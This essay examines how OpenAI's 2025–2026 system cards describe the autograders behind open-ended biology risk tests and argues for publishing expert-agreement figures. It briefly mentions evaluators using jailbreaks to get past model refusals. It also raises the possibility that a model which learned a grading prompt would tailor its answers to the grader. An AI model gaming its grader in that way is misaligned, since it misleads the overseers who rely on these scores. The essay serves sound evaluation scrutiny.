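Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. The versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI was preparing to launch refused every question about operational planning. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it also refused, and they used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from other models that refused. OpenAI discloses all of this, so readers can tell that a zero reflects refusal rather than ability.

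OpenAI calculates its error bars by resampling the model's attempts at each question. In the o3 card, it warns that this method can make the error bars too narrow because it leaves out some of the variation between questions. The error bars also don't account for any bias in the grader.

### OpenAI's biology tests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), which covers a model specialised in the life sciences, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) do not include the long-form questions in their lists of biology tests. Both lists include two sets of open-ended questions with shorter answers. The open-ended version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions about errors in published protocols. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and three questions about each.

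The table compares what OpenAI discloses about the graders in its descriptions of these tests.

| Test, model and date | Grader | Expert check of the grader | Agreement figure | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions, o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o1-preview | One biosecurity expert | None | How many answers the expert read; whether the grader was lenient or severe |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Not named | Not mentioned | None | Who or what graded the models' answers and the scientists' |
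| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Not named | Not mentioned | None | Whether a person or a model graded |
| TroubleshootingBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Not named | Not mentioned | None | Whether a person or a model graded; how it treated partly correct fixes |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not named | Not mentioned | None | Who or what graded the model's answers and the scientists' |

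The 2025 account of the long-form questions is thin, but it therefore still contains more about the grader than any of the other four. The newer tests may need less explanation, since checking one short fix against an answer key is easier than grading a long plan. But a short answer can still be partly right, or propose a workable fix that isn't in the key.

In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI gives more detail about a test in which the model designs DNA sequences than about the open-ended tests. It names the specialised prediction models that score the designs, including those it uses as a second check. The same level of detail about the open-ended tests would take one or two sentences.

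The lack of detail makes small differences hard to interpret. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 36.4% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended and GPT-5.5 scored 37.3%, a gap of about one question in 108. OpenAI says the newer model matches or beats GPT-5.5 on every biology test except a virology one, so it evidently regards this gap as a tie. That is reasonable, but the card gives no error bars or grader error rate to check it against. On TroubleshootingBench, the newer model led by 9.2 points. Variation between runs is less likely to explain a gap that large, though a grader biased toward the specialised model's style could account for part of it.

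ProtocolQA Open-Ended mattered more for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and the model scored below OpenAI's threshold only on this one. It scored 41.4%, or 45.4% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, against a threshold of 54%. At the higher score, the grader marked 54.6% of the answers wrong. If about one in six of those was actually right, and the grader marked no wrong answers as correct, the true score would have reached the threshold.

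An error rate of this size is conceivable. GPT models disagreed with a biology expert on 14% to 17% of criteria in the study of high-school answers, although those errors could go in either direction and the material was very different. Such an error rate would not have changed OpenAI's decision, since the model scored above the thresholds on the other three tests and the company treated it as having the capability anyway. It might have changed the decision for a model closer to the thresholds.

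The threshold also depends on grading, because it comes from the scores of 19 scientists with doctorates on the same questions. If the autograder graded them too harshly as well, the threshold is too low by a similar amount, and the comparison is fairer than the score alone suggests. OpenAI has also changed its description of the 54% threshold. In the o3 card, it was the experts' "consensus" score, and their median was 42%. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Both scores could happen to be 54%, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change.

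OpenAI's reporting of multiple-choice tests has improved. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI explains that to get one of SecureBio's virology questions right, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, which is the harder format that SecureBio recommends. OpenAI also reports how many experts took the test, their average score and how it derived its threshold. Reed and colleagues likewise had the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. The added detail makes the lack of information about open-ended grading more noticeable.

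In the part of the GPT-6 Astra card on sensitive conversations, OpenAI warns that graders and other details change over time, so scores from earlier cards may not be directly comparable. The same could be true of ProtocolQA Open-Ended, on which GPT-5.5 scored 37.3% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September. A reader can't tell whether the grader stayed the same between those two scores.

A developer may have checked its autograder even if its card doesn't mention doing so. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI reports scores on LifeSciBench but doesn't mention that independent experts scored a sample of answers to test the autograder. Liu and colleagues describe that test in a separate paper. OpenAI calls the benchmark "externally expert-judged" in the card, which could mean that experts graded the answers or only that they reviewed the tasks. When McCaslin and colleagues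 rate cards, they give no credit for information published elsewhere, because they want readers to find all the evidence in one place. That rule is sensible, but it makes a low rating weak evidence about what the company did.

### Where experts still do the work

In OpenAI's open-ended tests, experts now serve mainly as authors, reviewers and test-takers. Scientists wrote the TroubleshootingBench protocols and questions, other experts reviewed them, and scientists provided the comparison scores for ProtocolQA. This work doesn't show how accurately the autograder marks a model's answers, since it can misread an answer to even an excellent question.

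Some independent testers still question models by hand, as SecureBio's staff did with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods, which it describes in a separate full report. SecureBio also compares model scores on its knowledge tests with those of experts with doctorates. As with OpenAI's ProtocolQA, this comparison shows how the model ranks against people, but not how closely the grading of any free-text answers matched an expert's.

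OpenAI also relies on human uplift studies in the laboratory. It says in the GPT-6 Astra card that more of these studies might change its conclusion about the model's biological capability.

### Why might a developer leave out the check?

Reed and colleagues suggest two reasons why some information was missing from all the reports. Developers may not have thought it important, or some practical constraint may have discouraged them from including it. Reed and colleagues were discussing sample questions and prompting methods, but the same reasons could apply to graders. The first is plausible for the o3 card, which came out four months before STREAM. It is less convincing for the 2026 cards, though STREAM is voluntary.

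Security is a good reason to withhold a rubric or redact a grading prompt. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of experts, the number of answers they graded or the average gap between their scores and the autograder's. OpenAI can be just as brief about graders when the material is harmless. For example, it used GPT-4o to rate whether answers contained stereotypes about men and women, and the o3 card describes those ratings as consistent with people's but gives no figure.

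Developers may also worry that published test material will end up in a later model's training data. Reed and colleagues discuss this risk for sample questions. It could be worse for a grading prompt, because a model that had learned the prompt might write answers to suit the grader. OpenAI already looks for cases in which GPT-6 Astra reasons about how it will be graded. The training-data risk is another reason to keep the prompt private, but it isn't a reason to withhold the agreement figure.

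Contracts could limit what a developer reports when another organisation owns the test. SecureBio doesn't give AI firms the solutions or scoring information for its private tests, so a developer may not know enough to describe the grading. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators fill in the reporting items they know most about. OpenAI doesn't mention a contract when describing the tests in the table, and it made the open-ended version of ProtocolQA itself.

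Lack of time better explains why developers would skip a check than why they would not report one. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that several teams often test a model at once under intense commercial pressure. Finding 77 hours of expert time in the week before a release may be impossible. But developers can write down the result of a completed check in minutes. They can state just as quickly that they didn't have time for one, and that statement would earn full marks on that item.

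A developer might also prefer not to publish a poor result. An agreement figure that looked low would make readers doubt every score the autograder had produced, even if experts agreed with one another no better. McCaslin and colleagues warn generally about selective evidence, citing cases such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests. Nothing in OpenAI's cards suggests that it hid a bad result, but readers can't rule this out when a company reports validating agreement without giving a number.

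STREAM lets developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements only when the company had explained that it was withholding information for security reasons.

This could work for autograders, because suitable organisations already exist. Before OpenAI released o3, for example, the British and American government institutes both tested its biological capabilities. Besides access to the model, an institute assessing an autograder would need the rubrics, the grading prompt and a set of answers with both the experts' scores and the autograder's. Ideally, it would have its own experts grade a fresh sample.

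The statement would also have to be specific. Readers would learn about as little from an assurance that the developer had followed good practice as they did from OpenAI's mention of a "trusted biosecurity expert". A more useful statement would give how many answers experts graded, which model wrote them, and how many the autograder scored too high or too low. These details would not reveal any question, rubric or protocol step.
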